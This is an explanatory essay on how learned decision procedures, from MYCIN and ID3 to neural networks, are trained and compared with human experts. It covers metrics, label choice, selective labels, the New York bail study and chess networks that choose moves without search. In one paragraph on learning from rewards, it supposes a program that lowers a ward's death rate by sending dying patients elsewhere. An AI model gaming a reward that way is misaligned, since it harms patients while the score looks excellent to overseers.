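# Learning Decision Procedures from Data: How Neural Networks Come to Match or Surpass Human Experts, and How That Can Be Checked

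## What it means to learn a decision procedure from data

A decision procedure is a fixed way of getting from the facts of a case to a choice, so the same facts lead to the same choice no matter who applies it or when. Examples include a hospital's checklist for chest pain and the formula a bank uses to grant or refuse a loan. People can write such a procedure, or a computer can work one out from a record of past cases.

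A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns a decision procedure from example cases through training, which adjusts the parameters until the function's answers are close to the correct ones. No one writes down the rules the network ends up using, and usually no one can work them out afterwards. Neural networks interpret medical scans, choose moves in board games and estimate which defendants will miss a court date, and on some measured tasks they match or outperform specialists. Well before neural networks, people were already asking how a machine can surpass the people whose cases it learned from, and how to tell whether it has.

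### Asking experts for their rules

The direct way to get a procedure is to ask someone who already decides well. In the 1970s researchers did this to build expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. One of the best known, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford and recommended antibiotics for serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis as well. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of its builders' book on the project, gives a typical rule: if the bacterium came from the blood, is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9. The expert supplied the 0.9 by answering a prompt for a number from 1 to 10.

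According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum coined the name "knowledge engineering" for extracting such rules, adapting a phrase of the British AI researcher Donald Michie. A specialist told a programmer which rules to add or change. The programmer made the changes and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. The specialist then tried new cases until something went wrong, and they repeated the process. MYCIN's builders thought this loop was simple and effective, but they considered the time it took one of the key problems in building an expert system.

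Part of the trouble was that the specialist and the programmer did not share a vocabulary, and the words a doctor uses with a novice are probably too imprecise for a program that has to perform well. The builders had also assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see them, largely because they found it hard to assign a certainty to a new rule on its own. They could judge that one piece of evidence was stronger than another and weaker than a third, and work towards a number from those comparisons.

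Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that such interviews typically yield a few rules per day of work, while a task might need hundreds or even thousands. At three rules a day, 1,000 rules take about 330 working days. Feigenbaum called this slow pace the bottleneck.

The rules obtained this way could be very good. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student.

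MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best-rated faculty member received 50. With so small a gap on only ten cases, the study is stronger evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists than that it was better. Even the top score was only 65%, and the raters disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. When experts' opinions are used as the right answers, disagreement among the experts limits the score that anyone can reach.

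MYCIN was never used on the wards. Its builders retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes the retirement to what they had learned about bringing such a program into clinical practice, not to any dissatisfaction with the quality of its decisions.

### Inferring the rules from cases

The other route uses only cases with their correct answers, without the expert's explanations. Michie set a challenge of this kind using a chess endgame in which one side has a king and a rook and the other a king and a knight. The task was to decide, from features of the position alone, whether the knight's side was lost within a fixed number of moves. Chess masters recognised the relevant patterns easily but could not state them as rules, and Michie (1982) called the patterns "effectively impossible to program". The endgame suited the experiment because it is small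 enough for a computer to work out the true result of every position.

Quinlan's response was a program called ID3, which builds a decision tree: a series of questions about a case, each answer leading either to another question or to a verdict. His own illustration uses 14 Saturday mornings, each described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Nine were suitable for some unnamed activity and five were not. ID3 has to pick the question to ask first, and it picks the one that removes the most uncertainty, which it measures in bits. If a share *p* of the cases are suitable, the uncertainty is

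−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

For nine suitable mornings out of 14, this comes to 0.940 bits. Splitting the mornings by outlook leaves no uncertainty about the four overcast ones, which were all suitable. Two of the five sunny mornings and three of the five rainy ones were suitable, which leaves 0.971 bits in each group. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.694 bits, so splitting by outlook gains 0.246 bits. Humidity gains 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029. ID3 therefore splits by outlook first and repeats the calculation inside each group. In the finished tree, overcast mornings are suitable, sunny ones are suitable if humidity is normal, and rainy ones are suitable if there is no wind. The tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly without using temperature.

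Quinlan stressed that the tree should be right about mornings it was not built from. A list of the 14 mornings with their answers would also get those 14 right. He therefore preferred simpler trees, because a simple tree that fits the cases is more likely to have captured a real pattern. He also noted that if two cases have identical descriptions but different answers, no procedure that uses only those descriptions can tell them apart. This applies to neural networks as much as to trees.

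By the mid-1980s ID3 had found correct trees for sets of up to 30,000 cases with as many as 50 attributes each, but people could not always understand the trees it produced. The program built one tree from the complete set of positions in a chess endgame. That tree was always right and quick to run, but chess experts could not understand it.

### Simple formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with procedures drawn from data long before ID3, and the usual terms for the two methods come from Paul Meehl. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as human judgment based on informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues. The mechanical or statistical method uses a formal procedure, such as an equation, to make the prediction.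 Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed the roughly 20 studies that then existed, on outcomes such as whether parolees would stay out of jail, and found none in which clinicians predicted better than the statistical method.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies (about 45 to 64), depending on the analysis. Clinicians did better in no more than 5%, or about seven studies, according to Meehl's 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Saying that formulas beat experts would therefore overstate the result, since around half the studies, or somewhat more, were rough ties.

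The formulas were also simple. Robyn Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even a formula that gives every factor the same weight predicts numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition. One of his examples was the choice of a bullet for the Denver police.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) attributes the success of such crude rules to the terms of the contest: there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and only average performance is scored. In an invented example, 30 of 100 prisoners with identical records will reoffend. A rule that predicts "will not reoffend" for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who tries to pick out the 30 using only the record will, on average, correctly identify nine of them and correctly clear 49 of the other 70, for a total of 58. She does worse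 because she tries to distinguish between people with identical records. To beat the rule, she needs information that the record lacks, and she needs to use it well. Later researchers let clinicians use interviews that the formula did not have, and still found no evidence that the clinicians did better.

There are reasons to be cautious about generalizing these findings. In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi sets them beside other experiments in which people judge very well under natural conditions, and admits that he cannot reconcile the two. He suggests that the comparisons may not reproduce how clinicians work. Recht's conditions also exclude a lot. For example, a doctor who notices something wrong with a patient's walk is relying on data that no formula in 1954 could use unless a person first turned it into a number. Neural networks can work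 directly on images and sound, so there are now more tasks on which an expert can lose in the way Meehl described.

### How to score a decision procedure

Saying that one procedure beats another requires a way of counting. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. A specialist reads every scan and flags the people who should come back. Suppose also that all 10,000 later take a definitive test, so the clinic learns who has the disease (real clinics rarely learn this about everyone they screen).

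| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The specialist's sensitivity, the share of ill people she flags, is 80%. Her specificity, the share of healthy people she correctly does not flag, is 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. Only 80 of the 575 people she flags are ill, about 14%, because healthy people outnumber ill ones 99 to 1. At that ratio, a 5% error rate among the healthy produces far more flags than an 80% success rate among the ill. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 800 correct flags and 450 false ones, and 64% of those flagged would be ill.

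Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The specialist is right about 94.85% of the people she sees, while a procedure that flags nobody is right about 99% of them but misses every case of the disease.

Now the clinic trains a network on scans of 40,000 people from earlier years. Each scan has a label, which is the answer attached to a case, here "ill" or "healthy" according to the definitive test. These labeled scans are the training set. The 10,000 new people are the test set, which the clinic keeps out of training. The separation matters for the same reason it did with Quinlan's Saturday mornings. A network with enough parameters can fit its training cases almost perfectly by storing their peculiarities, so the clinic needs new cases to find out whether the network has learned anything else.

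The network gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and the clinic calls back everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones, so a comparison between the network and the specialist has to hold one of these two numbers constant. If the clinic sets the threshold so that the network flags 495 healthy people, as the specialist did, and the network catches 87 ill people to her 80, the network has done better at the same specificity.

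The area under the curve, or AUC, is a common way to judge the scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The clinic's 100 ill and 9,900 healthy people form 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs. If the ill person scores higher in 910,800 of them, the AUC is 0.92. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

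AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the network gives 200 people a probability of about 10%, and about 20 of them turn out to be ill, it is well calibrated in that range. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the AUC would still be 0.92. But those 200 people would now have a stated risk of about 5%, and a doctor who relied on that figure would underestimate their risk by half.

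### What "surpassing human knowledge" can mean

Suppose the network keeps catching 87 of every 100 ill people in each new group of patients, with the same false-alarm rate as the specialist. Saying that it "surpasses human knowledge" could mean three different things, and the clinic's count supports only one of them.

A network can make better decisions than experts on a measured task without having anything that people lack. Meehl's formulas did as well as clinicians or better on the same facts. MYCIN's rules came largely from specialists, and Yu and colleagues attributed its performance partly to its being systematic, since it checked for rare diseases every time. Consistency alone can be enough, which is also why a formula that imitates a judge can outperform that judge.

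A stronger claim is that the network uses information that people do not use, such as a faint texture in the scan that no radiologist looks at. The count of 87 is not evidence for this. Testing the claim requires finding out which features of the scan change the network's answer. Information that people do not use is also not always worth using. For example, if the clinic sends its sicker patients to a particular scanner, and that scanner leaves a mark in the corner of the image, a network can learn to rely on the mark, which specialists rightly ignore.

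The most ambitious claim is that the network contains knowledge that people could learn from it. The tree for Saturday mornings meets this standard easily, since anyone can memorise it in a minute. The chess tree baffled the experts, and both Michie and Quinlan declined to call it knowledge because they held that a person must be able to absorb a description and use it. That standard is demanding, and one can reasonably hold that a procedure which is always right embodies knowledge even if nobody can follow it. The clinic can still test whether people could learn from the network by showing its specialists what the network responds to, taking the network away, and seeing whether they catch more than 80 the next year.

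## Choosing what the network learns from

The clinic in the screening example trained its network on the results of a definitive test. It could instead have used the specialist's readings of the old scans, or let a program make decisions and scored them by what happened next. The training signal is the information used to judge how good a network's answers are during training. The usual signals are a recorded outcome, an expert's decision and a reward.

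A network can learn from expert decisions, recorded outcomes or rewards. Expert decisions are the quickest to get, since an expert can label a case as soon as she has examined it. But her time costs money, and the network learns her mistakes along with her skill. A recorded outcome is what later happened, such as a patient having a heart attack or a defendant missing a court date. Outcomes let a network find patterns that no expert has noticed, but they take time to collect, they are often missing for some cases, and the recorded event may not be quite the one that matters. A reward is a number that a program receives after acting, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. The program can learn from rewards without anyone knowing the right move, but it has to act many times, and it acts badly at first.

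### Labels from experts

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye, and graders place each photograph on a five-point scale from no disease to the most advanced stage. Graders often disagree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, cite earlier agreement scores of 0.40 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

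Krause and colleagues asked three retina specialists to grade the same photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until they agreed on a grade, a process called adjudication. Of 1,813 usable photographs, 210 showed moderate or worse disease by the agreed grades. Working alone, the specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of these. A majority vote of the three caught 185, or 88.1%. The other 25 were identified only through discussion, and the majority had graded 22 of them as having no retinopathy.

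If the specialists' misses had been independent, a majority vote would have caught about 87%, so voting did roughly as well as could be expected. A majority vote can correct a mistake made by one of three graders but not one shared by two, and some mistakes have causes that affect everyone. Krause and colleagues also compared the agreed grades with the majority vote of three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the extra retinal training. Artifacts that looked like disease, such as dust spots on the lens, caused 20% of the 193 disagreements. In another 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

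More training data can overcome random labeling errors, but not errors that graders make consistently. Suppose graders mislabel 10% of a group of similar diseased scans at random. The other 90% still carry the right label, so with enough scans the network's best answer for that group is still "ill". But if graders mistake every dust spot for a microaneurysm, all the dusty scans of healthy eyes carry the wrong label, and training on more of them would reinforce the mistake.

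Adjudication is too slow for a million scans. Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 photographs, about 0.22% of the number in their training set, which kept its unadjudicated grades. They used the adjudicated photographs to choose settings such as image resolution. Resolution matters because a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less in a 299-by-299 image and about seven pixels in a 779-by-779 one. When the researchers scored the network on mild or worse disease against majority votes, higher resolution seemed to improve the AUC by only about 1%. Against adjudicated grades, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984, so scoring against majority votes had missed most of the improvement. It is less clear how much the adjudicated set contributed to the final network, because the researchers also added training images and changed the network's design, and they did not isolate the set's effect.

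During adjudication, the three specialists corrected slips and also agreed on more precise definitions where the official scale was unclear, so the network was partly learning their own convention. Their agreed grade was still an opinion about a photograph, and this limitation also applies to using the same kind of grade to score the network.

Many organisations train networks on decisions already in their files instead of commissioning labels. Those decisions reflect both what the expert believed and what she wanted. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, Ribers and Ullrich (2020) treat doctors who prescribe antibiotics as differing both in how well they predict and in how they weigh the consequences. Two doctors who think an infection is equally likely to be bacterial may still prescribe differently because one worries more about unnecessary antibiotics.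 A network trained on their decisions receives only a yes or no for each case, so it can't separate what the doctor believed from what she wanted.

What a network learns also depends on whose decisions it is trained on. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike about 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. A network trained on the pooled decisions would learn a blend that might not match any one magistrate.

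Blending different people's decisions sometimes improves on them, since one person's quirks can cancel another's, but a prejudice that most of them share does not cancel. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of résumé screening, Cowgill (2020) shows mathematically that training on past human decisions can remove their bias only if the decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise the network reproduces the bias or makes it worse.

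Even newly collected labels depend on what people are asked. Asking whether a feature is present in an image is different from asking whether the image breaks a rule, and *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against using answers to the first question to train a system that will judge whether rules have been broken.

### Outcomes that can correct the experts

A network trained on radiologists' grades cannot learn what those grades leave out. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network on reports of pain from patients with knee osteoarthritis. Black patients report more pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same severity grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the knee may have painful damage that the standard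 grades do not capture.

The researchers trained a network to predict a knee's pain score from its X-ray alone. The scores came from a questionnaire. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. During training, the network also predicted 19 features that radiologists record, such as signs of joint damage.

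The radiologists' severity grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's severity score accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). *Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network also predicted patients' pain 61% better than the traditional measures. Since the network's only input was the X-ray, the extra information had to be in the image. Concluding that it was in the knee requires ruling out traces of the patient's race and cues like the scanner mark in the clinic example. Pierson and colleagues traced the smaller unexplained gap to the racial and economic diversity of the training patients, so the choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label.

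Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used patient outcomes to check doctors' decisions about whether to test emergency patients for heart attack. They built a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctor's decision did not match the prediction. A mismatch doesn't show that the doctor was wrong, because the doctor may have noticed something that was missing from the model's data. The patient outcomes can settle whether doctors had good reasons for these decisions. If they did, the patients they tested despite a low predicted risk should have benefited, and the patients they left untested despite a high predicted risk should have stayed well.

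Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that predictably low-risk patients got tests that did not benefit them, while predictably high-risk patients went untested and later suffered serious events, including death. A natural experiment confirmed these findings. Emergency staff test more on some shifts than on others, and patients do not choose their shift, so comparing shifts shows what additional testing does for similar people. Financial incentives could explain overtesting, but they do not easily explain overtesting and undertesting together. The researchers suggest instead that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

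Even "heart attack" has to be defined before a network can learn to predict it. In his slides for *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer asks which variable in the record should stand for it. One candidate is a raised level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, and another is a particular change in the electrocardiogram. These identify overlapping but different groups of patients, so a network trained on one will rank patients somewhat differently from a network trained on the other. He suggests asking how one would collect the data with an unlimited budget, and how drug trials collect it.

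### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known mistake of this kind. American health systems were picking out patients who needed extra care with a commercial program that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need, because sick people's care usually costs more and insurers already record it.

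Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, largely because Black patients had less access to care. If two people have the same illnesses but one generates $10,000 of bills a year and the other $8,000, a program that predicts both bills perfectly gives the second person a lower score. In the real program, researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

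The program could predict costs well and still misjudge need, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem. Finding it required comparing the program's scores with a separate measure of health. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses this study alongside the knee study, in which researchers chose the label to remedy an inequality.

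A better label can introduce errors of its own. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* measures reoffending by convictions rather than arrests, so that police suspicion alone does not count as a crime. The paper acknowledges that this measure misses undetected crimes and crimes that never lead to a conviction.

### Selective labels

In many fields a person's earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects testing as well as training because the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

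*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem of selective labels using probabilities. Let *X* be the facts on record, *Y* the outcome, and *D* = 1 the decision that allows the outcome to be observed. The network should estimate P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the facts. Training on cases with observed outcomes instead gives P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among people who received that decision. The two can differ whenever the decision-maker used information not in *X*.

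The standard correction gives extra weight to people with recorded outcomes if they belong to a type whose outcomes are rarely recorded. If judges release 20% of defendants of some type, each released defendant of that type counts five times. When judges release no defendants of a type, there is nobody to weight, and the network's predictions for that type are guesses based on people who differ from them. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

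De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling these gaps with expert decisions. They tried this on records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which reports to investigate. For the kinds of reports that workers almost never investigate, the method assumes the workers are right and labels each report as a case where the child was not later removed from home. This made little difference to overall performance on the real data. It helped a lot in a partly artificial version, where the researchers had made the workers' confident refusals correct, and testing on the observed cases alone did not reveal the ordinary model's weakness. But the method depends on the workers being right, so if they all share a blind spot, their errors become part of the labels the network learns from.

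### The bail study

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. This makes the decision unusually close to a pure prediction, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses it to compare judges with a learned procedure.

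In a 2017 working paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues started with 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and split the rest into 443,751 for training and 110,938 for testing. Their procedure was a large set of small decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. A neural network would have had the same difficulties with the training signal.

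Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Among the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. So the judges were releasing many people whose records correctly indicated a high risk.

To estimate what the model could achieve, the researchers ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing those with the lowest. They used the actual outcomes of defendants the judges had also released. For those the judges had jailed, they substituted the outcome rate of released defendants with similar records. At the judges' own release rate, the simulation produced 24.7% fewer failures to appear, or about 850 per 10,000 defendants instead of 1,130. Alternatively, using the model's ranking could keep failures at 1,130 while reducing the number of people jailed from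 2,640 to about 1,540, a 41.9% reduction according to the published version.

In the abstract, the first figure is a reduction in "crime", but in the New York analysis "crime" means failure to appear. Both figures are also calculated as if judges always followed the model, so they don't show what happens when real judges are given a risk score.

The filled-in outcomes are the weakest part of the simulation. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, the tattoos predict trouble, and judges never release anyone who has one. Every defendant with an outcome on record then has no tattoo, and the simulation wrongly gives tattooed defendants the same low risk. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tried an extreme assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, the simulation kept 58.3% of its reduction in failures to appear and 44.2% of its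 reduction in jailing, which means about 14% fewer failures or 19% fewer people in jail. Most of the reduction in failures came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and their outcomes are on record.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Another comparison doesn't require filling in missing outcomes. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The model then selects the 10 it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90 to be jailed. Their outcomes are known because the lenient judge released them. If 7 of the 10 failed to appear, jailing them would leave 80 released defendants and 11 failures, compared with the strict judge's 14.

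| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then model | 80 | 11 |

Jailing 10 more people prevents 7 failures if the model chooses them, while the strict judge's additional 10 jailings correspond to only 4.

The two sets of cases in this comparison must differ only by chance. In New York, which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. Within the same courthouse, period and day of the week, the researchers found no link between a judge's leniency and defendants' recorded traits. The terms of release must also be the same under both judges, since a different bail amount might change whether someone returns to court. The model must not have trained on the cases being compared. Real comparisons also need far more than 100 cases per judge, because a gap of three failures could easily be luck.

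The 11 failures result from decisions by both the lenient judge and the model. Crediting the model with the advantage assumes that the judge was not unusually good at spotting danger that the record does not show. If she was, her 10 original jailings might account for the advantage. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by training a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and applying it to those released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges had this skill, the stricter judges' defendants should have failed more often than the model predicted, but the predictions were about right.

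The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed another 6.6% of all defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures. With the same number of additional jailings, the model would have cut failures by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only another 2.8%. Only a third of the judges' additional detainees came from the riskiest 12% of defendants, though all of them could have come from that group. The method can only test making a lenient judge stricter, so it gives no information about releasing people whom the lenient judge jailed.

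The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, using their decisions as labels instead of outcomes. With the same 6.6% of additional jailings, the imitation cut failures by 13.4%, better than the judges it copied but worse than the model trained on outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever judges see beyond the record tends to mislead them. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that this could include remorse or a gang tattoo, which may be informative, but also demeanour and the judge's own fatigue. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues reviewed a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain. Faulty records, charges from outside the county, or details raised in the case but missing from the data explained all of them. So some departures from the pattern have reasons, although that study did not test whether those reasons led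 to better decisions.

### Aims that the label leaves out

A judge who releases someone likely to miss court may care less about attendance than about violence, racial disparities or the defendant's children. If so, a model can predict missed court dates better than she does without making better decisions.

Kleinberg and colleagues answered this by measuring how the model did on the other aims where they could. Releasing people by their risk of missing court also lowered rearrests by 11.1%, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those violent crimes could cut them by 57.3% at the same release rate. With no limits based on race, the model's jail population was 90.1% Black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants the model could jail at the judges' numbers, almost all of the reduction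 in missed court appearances remained.

The researchers had no data on jobs or family, so they pointed to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which judges who received guidelines based on risk predictions changed their decisions to follow them. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because judges may follow official guidelines out of deference or to protect themselves. The reply is strong for violence and race, but for aims that nobody recorded it is mostly an appeal to the law, which tells judges to set those aims aside. The researchers say the argument would fail for sentencing, where retribution, deterrence and remorse legitimately count but are not measured in the data.

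### Learning from rewards

Bail records cover only the decisions judges made, whereas a program that learns from rewards can try the other option and see what follows. For example, a bank could lend $1,000 each to 100 applicants it would normally refuse. If 30 of them never repaid anything, the bank would lose $30,000 before interest, but it would have outcomes for a group that was missing from its files. Cowgill points out that inconsistent human decisions do some of this by accident, because they let through people whom a consistent screener would always have rejected. Experimenting on defendants or patients deliberately means exposing people to decisions that the experimenters expect to be worse.

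In a board game, a bad decision does almost no harm, and a program can produce its own experience by playing against itself, which is called self-play. The rules settle who won, so there are no graders to disagree and no missing outcomes. However, the result gives little information about individual moves. A player who makes 40 moves and loses receives a single 0, which does not identify the move that lost the game, so the program needs many games to learn which moves tend to lead to wins.

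Outside games, someone has to define the reward, and the program learns to maximize it as written. If a hospital rewards a program for a low death rate on one ward, the program can earn the reward by sending dying patients to another ward. As with the cost-of-care program, the result would look excellent to anyone who checked only the score. A program that learns by acting can exploit a flawed reward further than one that predicts from old records, because it can keep trying new actions until it finds ones that raise the score, including actions that the person who defined the reward never thought of.

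## Training the network and turning its scores into decisions

A network usually starts with random parameters, so its first answers are worthless. The training algorithm then repeats a small correction millions of times. Each time, it compares the network's answer with the label, calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly.

### One training step

Take a network with a single parameter, a weight *w*. It multiplies its input *x* by *w* and converts the product into a probability:

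*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*wx*)).

With an input of 2 and a weight of 0.5, the product is 1 and the output is 0.731, so the network assigned the event a probability of about 73%. Suppose the event did not happen, so the label is 0.

The loss measures how bad an answer was. For yes-or-no labels it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Here that probability is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, so the loss is 1.313. The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, and 4.6 when it gives it only 1%, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

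Raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 would raise the loss from 1.313 to 1.328, so the weight should go down. Calculus gives the exact slope without testing another weight: (*p* − label) × *x* = 0.731 × 2 = 1.462. The weight moves by this slope times a step size that the builders choose. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.146 to 0.354. The output is then 0.670, which is still wrong but closer to the label, and the loss falls to 1.108.

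A step size of 10 would push the weight to about −14 and the output almost to 0. That output is nearly right for this case but very wrong for any case with the same input and the label 1. Training on cases with both labels also makes the output a probability. If 30 of every 100 cases with an input of 2 have the label 1, those 30 push the weight up, the other 70 push it down, and the pushes balance when the output is 0.30.

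A method called backpropagation works backwards from the loss and finds its slope with respect to every parameter in one sweep, even in a network with millions of parameters. The training program usually averages these slopes over a batch of examples before it adjusts the parameters.

### Features that nobody specified

With only one weight, the probability can only rise or only fall as the input increases. Larger networks stack layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a curved function or a cut-off to it.

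Layers matter because a single weighted sum can't make some decisions, such as sounding an alarm when exactly one of two sensors is on. If each sensor alone pushes the sum over the limit, both together push it further over. Two units in an earlier layer solve this problem. One switches on when at least one sensor is on, the other switches on when both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. A programmer could set this up by hand, but training can also find it, because each step adjusts the early weights in the direction that reduces the loss at the output. Units in early layers therefore come to compute things that later layers can use.

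In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in a network they had trained on positions from human games to predict the next move and the result. They used a second network to separate the first network's internal activity into 8,192 features, then took a sample of these and checked which positions activated them most strongly. Many features matched ideas that chess players have names for, such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, and a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The training data contained no labels for forks or pins. Other features made sense only once the researchers saw which squares they responded to. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

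### Why fitting the training cases is not enough

The loss measures errors only on the training cases. Suppose there are two training cases, with inputs 1 and 3, both labeled 0. A function that outputs 0 everywhere has zero loss, and so does a function that outputs 0 at 1 and 3 but rises to 1 in between. The two functions differ only on new cases, such as one with an input of 2.

Networks often learn the sensible function, but a low training loss does not guarantee it. With more examples, fewer bad functions fit the data. But examples help mostly in the range they come from. A million cases with inputs between 1 and 3 would provide little evidence about the right output for an input of 50.

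### Chess without search

Chess shows what networks can learn from a very large number of examples. A chess engine normally chooses its move by search, playing out many possible continuations and comparing the results. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to choose moves without searching. The researchers extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search, then estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion labeled moves. At 50 milliseconds per move, the labeling would have taken about 24 years on a single machine.

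The network receives a position and a possible move and estimates the chance of winning. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. The network could not play well from memorised answers alone, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the 10,000 test puzzles had appeared in training.

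Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among their networks and several engines:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
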